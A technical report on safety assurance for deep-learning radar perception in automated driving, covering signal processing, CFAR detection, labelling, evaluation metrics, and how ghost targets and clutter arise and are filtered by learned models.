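# Safety assurance of deep-learning radar perception for automated driving

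## How automotive radar and its learned models work

Automotive radar sends out radio waves, usually near 77 GHz, and uses their echoes to measure the distance, approach speed and direction of objects. Carmakers have long used it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes the car when a collision appears imminent. Developers of automated vehicles mount it beside cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In both uses, software must determine every few hundredths of a second whether an obstacle is real, so that the car brakes for real obstacles and not for false detections. Hand-written signal processing used to do this alone, but now the decision often comes from a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following written rules.

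A false target is any reported detection or object with no relevant real object at that place, whatever the cause. A missed object is a real object of interest that the system does not report. Tesla encountered both. In *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) recount how Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, explained in 2021 why the company had removed radar from Autopilot. He said the radar lost track of a hard-braking car ahead, made the car slow down under bridges, and missed a stationary vehicle at the side of a main road. Zhou and colleagues trace each fault to a limit of the older sensors. For instance, a radar that cannot measure height confuses an overhead bridge with something standing on the road.

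### From the chirp to the radar tensor

A measurement starts with a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency climbs at a steady rate. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, give the example of a sweep from 77 to 81 GHz in 40 millionths of a second. The wave strikes an object at distance $d$ and returns after a delay of $2d/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. A circuit called a mixer combines the outgoing and incoming waves and puts out their difference, the beat frequency. Both waves climb at the same slope $S$, so the gap between them stays constant for as long as they overlap:

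$$f_{\text{beat}} = \frac{2Sd}{c}$$

A chirp that sweeps 1 GHz in 40 microseconds has a slope of 25 MHz per microsecond. The echo from a car 60 metres ahead returns 0.4 microseconds late, so the beat frequency is 10 MHz. At 120 metres it would be 20 MHz. Several objects produce several beat frequencies at once. A Fourier transform splits the combined signal into these frequencies, which appear as separate peaks along a distance axis.

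How close together can two objects lie before their peaks merge? A transform that observes a signal for a time $T$ can separate two tones only if their frequencies differ by more than $1/T$. Put the beat-frequency formula into that condition and the chirp's duration and slope cancel, leaving only the bandwidth $B$ that the chirp sweeps:

$$\Delta d = \frac{c}{2B}$$

A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives a range resolution of 300,000,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.15 metres, or 15 cm. Sweeping the full 4 GHz reduces this to 3.75 cm.

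The radar measures relative speed from the phase of the beat signal, which is its position within the wave cycle. *Introduction to mmwave Sensing*, a training course by Rao from the chip maker Texas Instruments, shows why phase reveals small movements better than beat frequency does. If an object moves by one millimetre, the beat frequency shifts by 333 Hz, far too little for a 40-microsecond chirp to reveal, while the phase changes by half a cycle. The radar therefore sends a rapid series of chirps, called a frame, and uses a second Fourier transform to measure how the phase advances from one chirp to the next. A 5-millisecond frame can separate speeds about 1.5 km/h apart. If the phase advances by more than half a cycle between chirps, the measurement becomes ambiguous and an approaching car can look like a receding one. With chirps 40 microseconds apart, this happens above a closing speed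 of about 88 km/h, which two cars on a country road easily exceed. Designers who need a higher limit must space the chirps more closely.

Radar measures speed only along the line of sight. When a pedestrian crosses at a right angle in front of the car, their motion adds almost nothing to the measured speed, however fast they walk.

A radar needs more than one receiving antenna to measure direction. An echo from the side travels slightly further to one antenna than to its neighbour, and a third transform converts the resulting phase difference into an angle. With $N$ antennas spaced half a wavelength apart, the smallest angle the radar can separate straight ahead is $2/N$ radians. Eight antennas give about 14 degrees, which at 50 metres is a strip 12.5 metres wide, more than three traffic lanes. To separate smaller angles, manufacturers combine several transmitting and receiving antennas,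 so that 12 transmitters and 16 receivers act like 192 channels. The newer sensors of this type, sold as 4D radar because they measure elevation as well as range, azimuth and speed, reach about one degree according to Zhou and colleagues, or roughly 0.9 metres at 50 metres. Angle is still less precise than range and speed. *DRaGAN* (2026), which proposes a network for combining the points of several radars, describes range and speed as direct, precise measurements and the angle of arrival as an estimate.

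Rao points out that radar can separate two objects even if they differ in only one of these dimensions. A pedestrian beside a parked van differs from it in speed when walking towards the car, but if the pedestrian is standing still, the radar may have to separate the two by angle alone.

The transforms together produce the radar tensor, which is the full grid of signal power over range, azimuth, speed and sometimes elevation, before any threshold is applied. In K-Radar, a public research data set, one frame has 256 range, 107 azimuth, 64 speed and 37 elevation cells, or almost 65 million numbers in total. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a frame as 260 megabytes.

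### Why a pedestrian returns so little power

How brightly an object shows in that grid depends on its radar cross-section, a measure of how much of the arriving power it sends back towards the radar. Engineers express it in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm), where each increase of 10 multiplies the cross-section by ten. Zhou and colleagues cite test averages of 2 to 3 dBsm for pedestrians and bicycles, about 10 for ordinary cars and about 20 for large vehicles. At the same distance, a large vehicle therefore returns about 50 to 60 times as much power as a pedestrian.

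A radar echo weakens with distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to one sixteenth. If a radar can just detect a truck at 200 metres, it can just detect a pedestrian at a little over 70 metres with the same settings.

These are averages, and radar cross-section varies widely. Large flat surfaces act like mirrors at these wavelengths. Microcontroller Tips' *improved estimation of automotive radar signal strength faq* calculates that the rear of a delivery truck, two metres by three, would have a cross-section of 75 dBsm if it were a perfectly flat mirror. That is hundreds of thousands of times the average for large vehicles, and the formula holds only when the radar is far enough away. If such a surface turns slightly, most of the echo misses the radar.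 The cross-section of a person also varies. *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (2019) presents values for 24 GHz, the other common band for car radar, in which a frontal view gives the strongest return on average and horizontally polarised waves give a slightly stronger return than vertical ones.

### The threshold and the point cloud

Most of the grid holds only noise, and the classical way to find the rest is CFAR, constant false alarm rate detection, which sets a threshold from the noise around each cell. Alsharif, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds*, use a typical version. For each cell of the range–speed map, the algorithm averages the power in a surrounding window of nine by nine cells. It leaves out the central three by three, so that an object's own echo does not count as noise. It keeps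 the cell if

$$\frac{E}{\hat{\mu}} > \tau$$

where $E$ is the power in the cell, $\hat{\mu}$ the estimated noise and $\tau$ the chosen threshold. Because the bar rises and falls with the local noise, the share of empty cells that cross it by chance stays roughly the same everywhere. That share still matters. If noise crosses the threshold in one cell out of 10,000, a map of 8,192 cells, the size in this experiment, yields nearly one false detection per measurement.

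Setting $\tau$ involves a tradeoff between missed objects and false detections. Rao gives 15 to 20 dB above the noise as typical, while Zhou and colleagues report that safety-critical uses go to 10 dB or less to miss fewer real objects. By the fourth-power law, lowering the threshold by 5 dB lets the radar detect a given pedestrian from a third further away, but it also lets more noise through. The method can also miss a pedestrian near a truck, because the truck's echo can spill into the window around the pedestrian and raise the noise estimate, leaving the pedestrian's echo below the threshold.

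The processor estimates an angle for each surviving peak, which gives a detection point with range, angle, relative speed and signal strength. The points from one measurement form the point cloud. Conventional software then groups neighbouring points into objects, discards groups with very few points as outliers, and tracks the rest over time with a filter that bridges short gaps in detection. The outlier rule removes noise, but it may also discard a distant pedestrian who produces very few points.

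Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection discards most of the radar measurement. At the default setting of RADIal, a public data set that includes the raw signal, 5.7 per cent of cells remain. The processor then keeps only the strongest direction for each remaining peak and discards the pattern of weaker responses at other angles. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that CFAR removes everything below the threshold before any later network can learn from it. Off-the-shelf commercial sensors output points or finished objects, and the maker's filtering determines what these contain. Anyone who tests a network on such a sensor is therefore also testing signal processing that they can neither inspect nor change.

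### Where learned models enter

Neural networks are now used at three points in this chain. One is cleaning, where a network takes a noisy tensor or point cloud and returns a better one. Wu and colleagues describe two designs with different risks. CORENet learns a mask that selects which measured returns to keep, so its output contains only returns the radar received. R2LDM uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to generate a denser cloud with six to ten times as many points. Either design can delete a real pedestrian, but a generator like R2LDM can also place points where the radar measured nothing.

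A network can also replace the threshold, learning from examples which returns belong to real surfaces instead of comparing each cell with its neighbours. DenserRadar, another system in the same review, learns to recover valid returns using examples taken from lidar scans stitched together over time. The motive is to keep valid measurements that, according to *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026), CFAR and similar rules can discard when extracting points.

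Learned models are most studied at the last stage of processing, where a network turns points or tensors into classified objects, each with a position, a size and a label such as "car" or "cyclist". *FreqPKC* (2026) groups these networks by the type of input they take. Those that take point clouds are mostly adapted from lidar networks. PointPillars, a common choice, sorts the points into vertical columns over a map of the road, summarises each column with a small network and processes the resulting map as an image. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) similarly writes radar measurements into the colour channels of a bird's-eye image and runs an adapted detector on it.

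All of them are limited by how few points the radar returns. *Object detection for automotive radar point clouds* (Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) compared five detectors on data from four conventional 77 GHz sensors in the bumper of a test car. Even with half a second of measurements pooled into each sample, the paper's counts work out to an average of 19 points per pedestrian, 39 per car and 99 per truck, with about 250 background points for every pedestrian point.

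Tensor-based networks skip the point cloud. RADE-Net, the model of Leitgeb and colleagues, first shrinks the K-Radar tensor from 260 to 21 megabytes by keeping only the strongest value along the speed axis and along the elevation axis. An image-style network then produces a confidence between 0 and 1 for each object class in each range-azimuth cell. Where the confidence exceeds a cutoff, the model fits a box, then removes overlapping duplicates. The shrinking alone took 1.1 seconds per frame in an implementation not yet optimised for speed, which is too slow for a moving car. Whoever sets the cutoff must still choose between more false targets and more missed objects, but the cutoff now applies to a learned confidence instead of a measured power ratio.

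### Labels from lidar and cameras

Training any of these models requires labelled examples. People can recognise much less in a radar point cloud than in a photograph, and Meyer (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Perception on Radar Data for Autonomous Driving*, calls annotating objects in one by hand "basically impossible". The labels therefore come from other sensors. Meyer's team mounted radar, lidar and camera on one car and aligned them with calibration targets. Annotators set the position and orientation of each object's bounding box mainly from the lidar, then corrected its height and class from the camera image. To save work, a network trained on the existing boxes proposed new ones, and people corrected the frames where its predictions were least certain. The resulting dataset contains 500 frames with around 3,000 objects.

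Larger data sets are labelled in much the same way, and the method's errors pass into the labels. Sensors rarely take measurements at the same instant. Zhou and colleagues calculate that an offset of 50 milliseconds displaces an object by one metre at a relative speed of 20 metres per second. A box drawn from lidar may also enclose clutter, which consists of real echoes from the road surface, rain or roadside rather than from objects of interest. It can also enclose ghost targets, which are false targets caused by echoes that reached the radar via another surface. A careless labelling scheme trains the network to classify all these points as part of a car.

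The sensors used for labelling also miss objects. Meyer's lidar had only 16 beams, which spread apart with distance, and it often returned nothing from distant vehicles that the radar detected clearly. The team labelled these vehicles too, along with cars hidden from both lidar and camera, by finding them in earlier or later frames. If annotators skip this step, a radar network that correctly detects a distant car is penalised for a false detection in both training and testing.

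### Counting the errors

Scoring begins by matching reports to labels, usually by overlap, which is the volume that the reported and true boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. A report is correct if it overlaps a true box by more than a set fraction, and a false positive otherwise. A true box without a match is a false negative, called a missed object here. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system finds.

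In this example with invented numbers, an engineer scores one model at three confidence cutoffs on a test drive containing 100 real objects, then repeats the test at the middle cutoff in a city the training data did not cover.

| Setting | Reports | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cutoff | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Middle cutoff | 90 | 81 | 90% | 81% |
| Low cutoff | 120 | 90 | 75% | 90% |
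| Middle cutoff, new city | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |

At the middle cutoff the model produces 9 false targets and misses 19 objects. Lowering the cutoff finds nine more objects but adds 21 false targets. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one score from 0 to 100 by adding up the precision at each cutoff, weighted by the recall gained there. For the first three rows, the sum is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.31 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.75, or about 0.85, which gives a score of 85. Some studies instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single cutoff, which is also 85 per cent in the middle row.

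An AP score is hard to interpret without its test conditions. Meyer's radar-and-camera model scored 61 when only fully visible cars counted and 45 when all cars did. RADE-Net, trained on cars alone, scored 64.1 with a required overlap of 0.3 and 39.0 with 0.5. Object class matters most. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on four classes, it scored 56.8 for cars, 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. They attribute the low pedestrian and bicycle scores mainly to low radar cross-section, artefacts from larger objects that cover smaller ones, and the small number of pedestrians and cyclists in the data. Their experiment does not separate these causes, which matters because more data would help with the shortage of examples but not with the low radar cross-section.

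These measures can test whether networks perform worse without the information that CFAR discards. Early evidence suggested that they perform much worse. On RADIal, a network given the range–speed map had a recall of 82 per cent, averaged over cutoffs, while a point-cloud network had 32 per cent at the same precision. Alsharif and colleagues repeated the comparison with a point-cloud network better suited to radar. Its recall was 93.5 per cent with points at the default density, though precision fell to 89 per cent, so most of the earlier gap came from the network. When they varied the threshold, F1 was 81 per cent with 0.7 per cent of cells kept, 90 per cent with 5.7 per cent kept, and matched the full map's 91.5 per cent with about 31 per cent kept. Meyer had set out to show that tensors outperform point clouds but found that point clouds did slightly better.

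So using a point cloud need not reduce performance if the detection threshold is low enough. But RADIal's object labels cover only vehicles, which reflect strongly, so the result may not hold for pedestrians, whose echoes are closest to the threshold.

The last row of the table illustrates domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on that is large enough to change its performance. The same model now misses 40 objects instead of 19. A new city can cause this, as can weather, unfamiliar objects, interference from other cars' radars, or a different sensor. RADIal's radar transmits from all its antennas at once and tells them apart by shifting each one along the speed axis, which leaves a repeating pattern in the map. A network trained on those maps learns with the pattern present, but another manufacturer's radar may not produce it. Wu and colleagues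 warn that an algorithm trained on one sensor may have learned that sensor's processing pipeline rather than anything general about radar.

### Who is watching

How much a perception error matters depends on whether a person is also watching the road. The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed while a person monitors everything. Tesla's system is at level 2 in Meyer's survey. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic for Mercedes's system, but a person must be ready to take over. Levels 4 and 5 need no human driver, and Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4. This report uses automated driving system (ADS) to mean a system that does the whole driving task, with no driver supervising, within its operational design domain,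 which is the set of road, speed and weather conditions it is designed for.

If a driver overlooks one hazard in a hundred and automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses one in ten, both will miss one hazard in a thousand, provided they fail independently. They may not, since darkness or glare can make a driver miss exactly the person who is also hard for the sensors to detect. A car whose AEB misses an object is no worse off than a car without AEB, but braking for a false target creates a new danger, especially for the people in the car behind. A designer of AEB therefore has good reason to set a high cutoff and accept the misses.

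That reasoning fails without a driver. If the perception system misses an object, nothing else in the car will brake for it. A radar that misses one object in ten leaves the whole system with that miss rate unless a camera or lidar detects some of what the radar missed. False braking is no safer without a driver, so an ADS needs few missed objects and few false targets. Moving the cutoff reduces one but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better sensor, a better model, or a second sensor that fails under different conditions.

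## Ghost targets and clutter, and how learned filters remove them

A car's radar produces false targets even in clear weather with no other radar nearby. Receiver noise causes some of them, but noise rarely crosses the detection threshold in the same place twice, so a tracking filter removes most of these. False targets caused by echoes from the scene are harder to remove because they recur from one measurement to the next, often with a believable distance and speed.

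### Road echoes, sidelobes and wrong angles

Clutter is the simplest case. *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review by Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes road echoes in front of the vehicle as barely distinguishable from the echoes of relevant objects.

Sidelobes arise when the processor estimates direction. A limited number of antennas cannot confine an echo to a single angle, so some of its power spreads into other directions at the same range. If the echo is strong enough, this power also crosses the detection threshold and forms a ring of false detections around the radar. Sidelobes can also hide real objects. Roldan, Palffy and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* that the sidelobes of a nearby object can be 20 dB, or a hundred times, stronger than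 the echo of a distant pedestrian.

The measured angle can also be wrong. If antennas are more than half a wavelength apart, two different directions can produce the same phase pattern, and the processor may report the wrong one. The radar that Roldan and colleagues used has 86 evenly spaced channels horizontally but only a few, with gaps, vertically. Its height estimates are therefore poor, and the team discarded everything more than 20 degrees above or below the horizon.

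Motion adds another error when the transmitters take turns. An object approaching at 10 metres per second moves 0.3 millimetres in 30 microseconds, which shifts the phase by about 55 degrees. Unless the processor corrects for this shift, it estimates the wrong direction for the object. The correction requires the object's speed, and the method Roldan and colleagues used to resolve ambiguous speeds works only when a range–speed cell contains a single object.

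### The geometry of a reflection

A ghost target requires a surface that reflects radar like a mirror. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, and any surface smooth on that scale will reflect it this way. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) contains ghosts produced by plastered walls, metal containers, parked cars, guard rails and even a concrete kerb.

Suppose a car is 30 metres straight ahead and a flat wall runs parallel to the road, 4 metres to the left. The wall creates a mirror image of the car 4 metres behind its surface, and so 8 metres to the left of the real one. The image's distance from the radar is

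$$\sqrt{30^2 + 8^2} = 31.05 \text{ metres}$$

at an angle of 14.9 degrees. A signal that bounces off the wall in both directions travels exactly as far as it would to a real car at that spot, so the radar places a car there. A signal can also bounce off the wall in only one direction. It then covers 31.05 metres one way and 30 metres the other, and the radar, which halves the total, measures about 30.5 metres. The direction depends on the last surface the signal touched before it returned.

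| Path of the signal | Range | Direction | Apparent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, car, radar | 30.00 m | 0° | 30.0 m ahead |
| Radar, wall, car, radar | 30.52 m | 0° | 30.5 m ahead |
| Radar, car, wall, radar | 30.52 m | 14.9° | 29.5 m ahead, 7.9 m left |
| Radar, wall, car, wall, radar | 31.05 m | 14.9° | 30.0 m ahead, 8.0 m left |

One of these ghosts lies half a metre behind the point that reflected the signal. A car is more than four metres long, so this ghost falls inside the car's outline and does little harm. When the wall is farther away, the ghost separates from the object. If a pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead and the wall is 10 metres to the side, the pedestrian's mirror image is 22.4 metres away. A signal that bounces off the wall on only the outward or the return path then produces a ghost at 16.2 metres, on the open road 6 metres behind the pedestrian.

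Under the fourth-power law, the extra metre in the first example weakens the mirror image by only 0.6 dB. The image is weaker than the car's direct echo mainly because the wall absorbs and scatters part of the signal at each bounce, so a smooth metal surface can produce a ghost nearly as strong as the real object. Raising the detection threshold would then remove many real objects before it removed the ghost.

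Reflections off the road surface are less of a problem. The signal meets the road at a shallow angle, so the object appears almost at its true position. Kraus and colleagues point out that a radar can also detect a car hidden behind another one when the signal reflects off the road beneath the nearer car.

### Which ghosts survive tracking

A tracking filter keeps detections that move as a real object could, which includes mirror images. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the image's velocity as the real velocity with the component perpendicular to the wall reversed. If the car in the example drives parallel to the wall, its image does too. When the real car approaches at 10 metres per second, the radar measures 9.66 for the image and 9.83 for the one-way bounces, because those signals travel wholly or partly along the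 angled path. Both are normal speeds for a car. A pedestrian who steps from the wall towards the lane produces an image that moves away from the road at the same pace.

The image also stays in the same place when the radar moves, because its position depends only on the object and the wall. Two radars at opposite ends of a bumper would therefore locate it in the same place, and a rule that accepts any detection confirmed by a second radar would accept this ghost. Ghosts from one-way bounces do shift with the radar's position. An image lasts as long as the surface stays flat and in the right place, which for a guard rail can be a long stretch of road.

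A map can help identify ghosts in some places. Nothing can drive behind a tunnel wall, so software can discard a car reported there. The opposite carriageway lies behind a central guard rail, so a car there is normal, although a ghost would appear to be driving the wrong way. On a bend, the outer rail can be directly in front of the radar-equipped car, so a ghost behind the rail appears straight ahead.

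Moving objects produce more of the ghosts that reach the tracker than stationary objects do. Kraus and colleagues explain that a moving object stands out from the many stationary surfaces around it, so it crosses the CFAR threshold more easily. Its reflections also stand out and cross the threshold more easily.

Ding and colleagues simulated four objects moving near a 2D radar and a reflecting surface, and compared trackers with and without a model of these paths. Without the model, the tracker produced about 91 false positions per run and missed 20 of 194 true ones. Adding the model cut the false positions to 35, and a better rule for starting new tracks cut them to 9. The simulation was a weak test of distant mirror images, because the ordinary tracker could start tracks only near the places where real objects entered. Its false tracks came mostly from one-way bounces close behind those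 objects.

On a real recording of three pedestrians and a cyclist beside a wall, the gain from the path model was much smaller. The ordinary tracker reported 10 false positions and missed 2 of the 112 true ones. With the path model and the same rule for starting tracks, the tracker reported 7 false positions and missed 3 true ones. Both trackers could start new tracks only in the first three frames, so a ghost that appeared later could not start one.

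### Tests based on path and angle

Engineers can use the geometry of the echoes to recognise a ghost. *RISE* (2025), an indoor system with a fixed radar, treats the nearest strong echo as the person and a slightly more distant echo in the same direction as a one-way bounce. It then looks for a matching echo at the same range as the bounce but in another direction. These rules suit a room with one person in it, but on a road they could misclassify a second car as a reflection of the first.

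A more general test compares the direction in which a signal left the radar with the direction from which it returned. The two angles are equal for a direct echo, but for a one-way bounce in the example, one is 0 degrees and the other is 14.9 degrees. A radar with several transmitters and several receivers can estimate the departure angle from the phase pattern across its transmitters and the arrival angle from the phase pattern across its receivers.

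Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, improve this test for weak signals with an algorithm called TIGRE. It estimates a grid $X$, in which $X_{g,q}$ is the strength of the signal that arrived from direction $g$ after leaving in direction $q$. Real objects appear on the diagonal and ghosts off it. In each round, the algorithm looks for a grid that fits the received signal while keeping this penalty small:

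$$\sum_{g,q} \lambda_{g,q}\,\frac{|X_{g,q}|^2}{|X^{\text{old}}_{g,g}|^2 + |X^{\text{old}}_{q,q}|^2 + \epsilon}$$

The weights $\lambda$ scale the penalty, $X^{\text{old}}$ is the previous round's estimate, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A one-way bounce always shares one of its two directions with the object that caused it. If the previous round found no object in either direction, the denominator is tiny and the penalty is large, so the algorithm removes the supposed ghost as noise.

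Kweon and Monga tested TIGRE only in simulation, with eight transmitting and eight receiving antennas and a signal 10 dB above the noise. For one object with two ghosts, the squared error of the grid was 0.59, compared with 4.58 for the earlier method it builds on. The earlier method's error exceeded the true grid's total power of 1.74. With three objects, the error was 1.57 for TIGRE and 5.62 for the earlier method. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rate, which would require a rule for when a grid entry counts as an object. Each estimate took 1.2 to 2.1 seconds, while a car radar typically delivers ten or more measurements per second.

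More fundamentally, the angle test cannot catch signals that bounce off the wall in both directions. Such a signal leaves and returns at 14.9 degrees, so it lies on the diagonal with the real objects. Kweon and Monga leave these paths out because they are longer and therefore weaker, or easy to tell apart by distance. But in the first example the extra distance weakens the signal by only 0.6 dB, and when Kraus and colleagues labelled the ghosts of their pedestrians and cyclists by path, 36 per cent of the points were of this kind. These mirror images are also the most likely to survive tracking.

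### Networks that label each point

Neural networks can learn to recognise ghosts from examples, without a model of each wall. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2020) showed that an existing radar classifier could learn to recognise ghosts as an extra class, which reduced false positives in some settings. The Radar Ghost Dataset followed a year later, with 111 hand-labelled sequences, 71 minutes in total, from two 77 GHz radars in the bumper of a stationary car. In each sequence, a pedestrian or cyclist moves away and returns near a reflecting surface. Annotators marked the surface on a map of the radar points, and a tool calculated where its ghosts should appear. About 600,000 points belong to real objects and 100,000 to ghosts.

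The team first trained two detectors without ghost labels. Ghosts caused between 36 and 59 per cent of their false positives, depending on the detector and on whether it had to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists. The largest share of these were ghosts from one-way bounces that appeared in the same direction as the real person. The scenes were chosen for their reflections, so ghosts probably cause a smaller share of false positives in ordinary driving.

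The team then added ghost labels. The network, a version of PointNet++, takes points from three measurements, each with its position, signal strength, speed and age, and assigns each point to a class. All test scenes were at locations absent from the training data. F1 measures how well the network labelled individual points, and average precision (AP) measures how well one of the two detectors built on it found whole objects at a required overlap of 0.3.

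| Classes in training | F1, real points | F1, ghost points | AP, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects only | 95.4 | – | 87.0 |
| Real objects, one ghost class | 91.4 | 72.8 | 80.4 |
| Real objects, three ghost classes | 93.8 | 52.3 to 71.6 | 79.9 |

When trained with ghost labels, the network could identify most ghosts but became worse at finding real pedestrians and cyclists. Kraus and colleagues do not establish why. A network without a ghost class can already learn to treat ghosts as background, so the extra class may add little for the detector while making classification harder near walls, where even the annotators sometimes could not tell the signal paths apart. Separate ghost labels may still be useful to a tracker that models reflections.

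The network relied heavily on speed. Without it, F1 fell to about 60 for real objects, about 15 for ghosts arriving from the object's direction, and below 5 for ghosts arriving from the wall. Speed is easiest to use when the car carrying the radar is stationary, because everything that isn't moving has a measured speed of zero. When the car moves, walls and parked vehicles also have speeds relative to the radar, so the processor must first subtract the car's own motion.

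*Ghost Target Detection in 3D Radar Data* (Chamseddine, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on a moving car. Its network, based on the older PointNet, labels each point real or ghost from the point's position, speed and signal strength and the car's speed and turn rate. The radar measures height and gives about 1,000 points per frame. The dataset has 9,321 frames from five drives that included city streets, motorways and tunnels, and each test used a drive the network had not trained on. The network's F1 score for ghosts was 73.9, compared with 71.7 without the car's motion and the other changes. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the filter would miss about one in four ghost points, and about one in four of the points it deleted would be real.

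The labels limit how far this result can be trusted. Software labelled each radar point real if lidar measured a surface within one metre of the same depth, and a ghost otherwise. These labels agreed with manual ones 93 per cent of the time. But a car that radar detects and lidar misses, like the distant vehicles that Meyer's 16-beam lidar missed, becomes a ghost in the training data, so the network learns to delete the objects for which radar is most useful. Lidar also produces ghosts. In tests for *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a detector using ordinary lidar processing reported pedestrians at 67.9 per cent of the ghost reflections from glass. A learned filter cut this to 1.3 per cent. Where a lidar ghost and a radar ghost coincide, automatic labelling would treat both as real.

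Other researchers train filters against clutter in general. *RadarScenes* (Schumann, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) contains more than four hours of driving with hand-labelled moving objects, but it puts everything else, including buildings, parked cars and false points, into a single background class. In *Tackling Clutter in Radar Data* (2023), Kopp, Kellner and colleagues wrote software to separate the false points from the real objects in that class, and trained PointNet++ networks on the result. They use "clutter" for any point without a corresponding real object, which includes ghosts. *Simultaneous Clutter Detection and Semantic Segmentation of Moving Objects for Automotive Radar* (2023) uses one network both to detect clutter and to classify moving objects. Its two sets of labels sometimes appear to conflict, for instance when a rare kind of vehicle counts as a moving object in one set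 and has no class in the other.

In 2026, most networks deal with false points as part of object detection instead of labelling them separately. *DRIFT* (Pei, Palffy and Gavrila, 2026) uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a scene and so could in principle link a ghost to the car and the wall that produced it. Its mean AP on View-of-Delft, a public set of city drives, was 52.6, against 45.4 for the established detector CenterPoint. AP combines false targets and missed objects in one score, so it does not show how many of the errors involved ghosts. *SD4R* (2026) estimates how likely each point is to belong to each class, excludes the noisy points, and generates extra points on the objects it classifies as real. If it mistakes a ghost for a real object, it may make the ghost denser and more convincing.

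All these networks receive a point cloud that earlier processing has thinned. *STAR* (2026) notes that this processing usually selects points without regard to what the detector needs. According to *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (September 2026), existing methods still have difficulty keeping object points while suppressing false ones on complex roads.

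### Detectors that replace the threshold

Roldan and colleagues replaced CFAR with a network that takes the radar tensor from three successive measurements and marks each cell of a grid as occupied or empty. The grid has 500 range, 240 azimuth and 44 elevation cells. To make the labels, the team cropped lidar points to the radar's field of view and a range of 50 metres, removed the road surface because radar hardly detects it, and marked every cell that contained a remaining point as occupied. Removing the road also trains the network to ignore road echoes. The dataset, RaDelft, contains 16,975 frames from seven drives in the Dutch city of Delft. The team trained the network on five drives and tested it on the other two.

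Because this radar measures height poorly, the team also ran the test without elevation. The last column is the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each radar point to the nearest lidar point plus the average distance from each lidar point to the nearest radar point.

| Detector | Occupied cells found | False-alarm rate | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR, with elevation | 0.41% | 0.015% | 6.73 m |
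| Network, with elevation | 63.5% | 2.86% | 1.64 m |
| CFAR, without elevation | 11.6% | 3.1% | 4.11 m |
| Network, without elevation | 74.8% | 1.12% | 2.92 m |

The 99.6 per cent miss rate for CFAR counts occupied cells in the lidar grid, not whole objects. CFAR reports only a few peaks per object, while the lidar grid fills in the whole visible surface. A calibration error of a few centimetres also moves a correct peak into the wrong cell, and the network can learn to compensate for such an offset, unlike CFAR. The results without elevation are better evidence for the network, because it found more occupied cells than CFAR and raised fewer false alarms. Roldan and colleagues attribute many of the CFAR false alarms to rings of sidelobes, which the network largely suppressed.

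With a false-alarm rate of 2.86 per cent, one frame would contain about 150,000 false cells and only 34,000 correct ones, because the grid has 5.3 million cells and only about 1 per cent are occupied. Many of the false cells border real objects, which the network makes slightly too large, and these are far less dangerous than an isolated ghost in the lane. The metric counts both equally, so the results don't establish how often the detector would report an obstacle on an empty road. One encouraging example, given Tesla's trouble with bridges, is a frame recorded under a large, low bridge. The road ahead was free of false detections, though a bus merged with the bridge's ceiling.

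The same experiments show how a good average can hide missed objects. Keeping only the strongest 10 per cent of cells before running the network improved the Chamfer distance from 1.64 to 1.43 metres and reduced false alarms to 0.98 per cent. But the share of occupied cells found fell from 63.5 to 45.5 per cent. Roldan and colleagues warn that this filtering could remove weak reflectors. The paper gives no separate detection rate for pedestrians.

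Some researchers prefer to improve statistical detection methods. *Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection in mmWave Automotive Radar* (2025) tests the spread of power over a whole segment of the range–speed map instead of one cell. The paper acknowledges that deep networks detect better, but argues that they are typically built for controlled environments, make decisions that are hard to explain, and strain the small processors in car radars.

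### Deleting clutter and losing a pedestrian

Every filter described so far removes some of the radar data, and a pedestrian's weak return can resemble clutter. Brühl and colleagues illustrate this with a scene in which a car and one pedestrian return strong detections, a second pedestrian returns a single weak one, and the ground returns several strong ones. A filter that keeps only strong points produces a false obstacle on the empty ground and misses the second pedestrian. Lowering the threshold recovers the pedestrian but also lets through more ground echoes.

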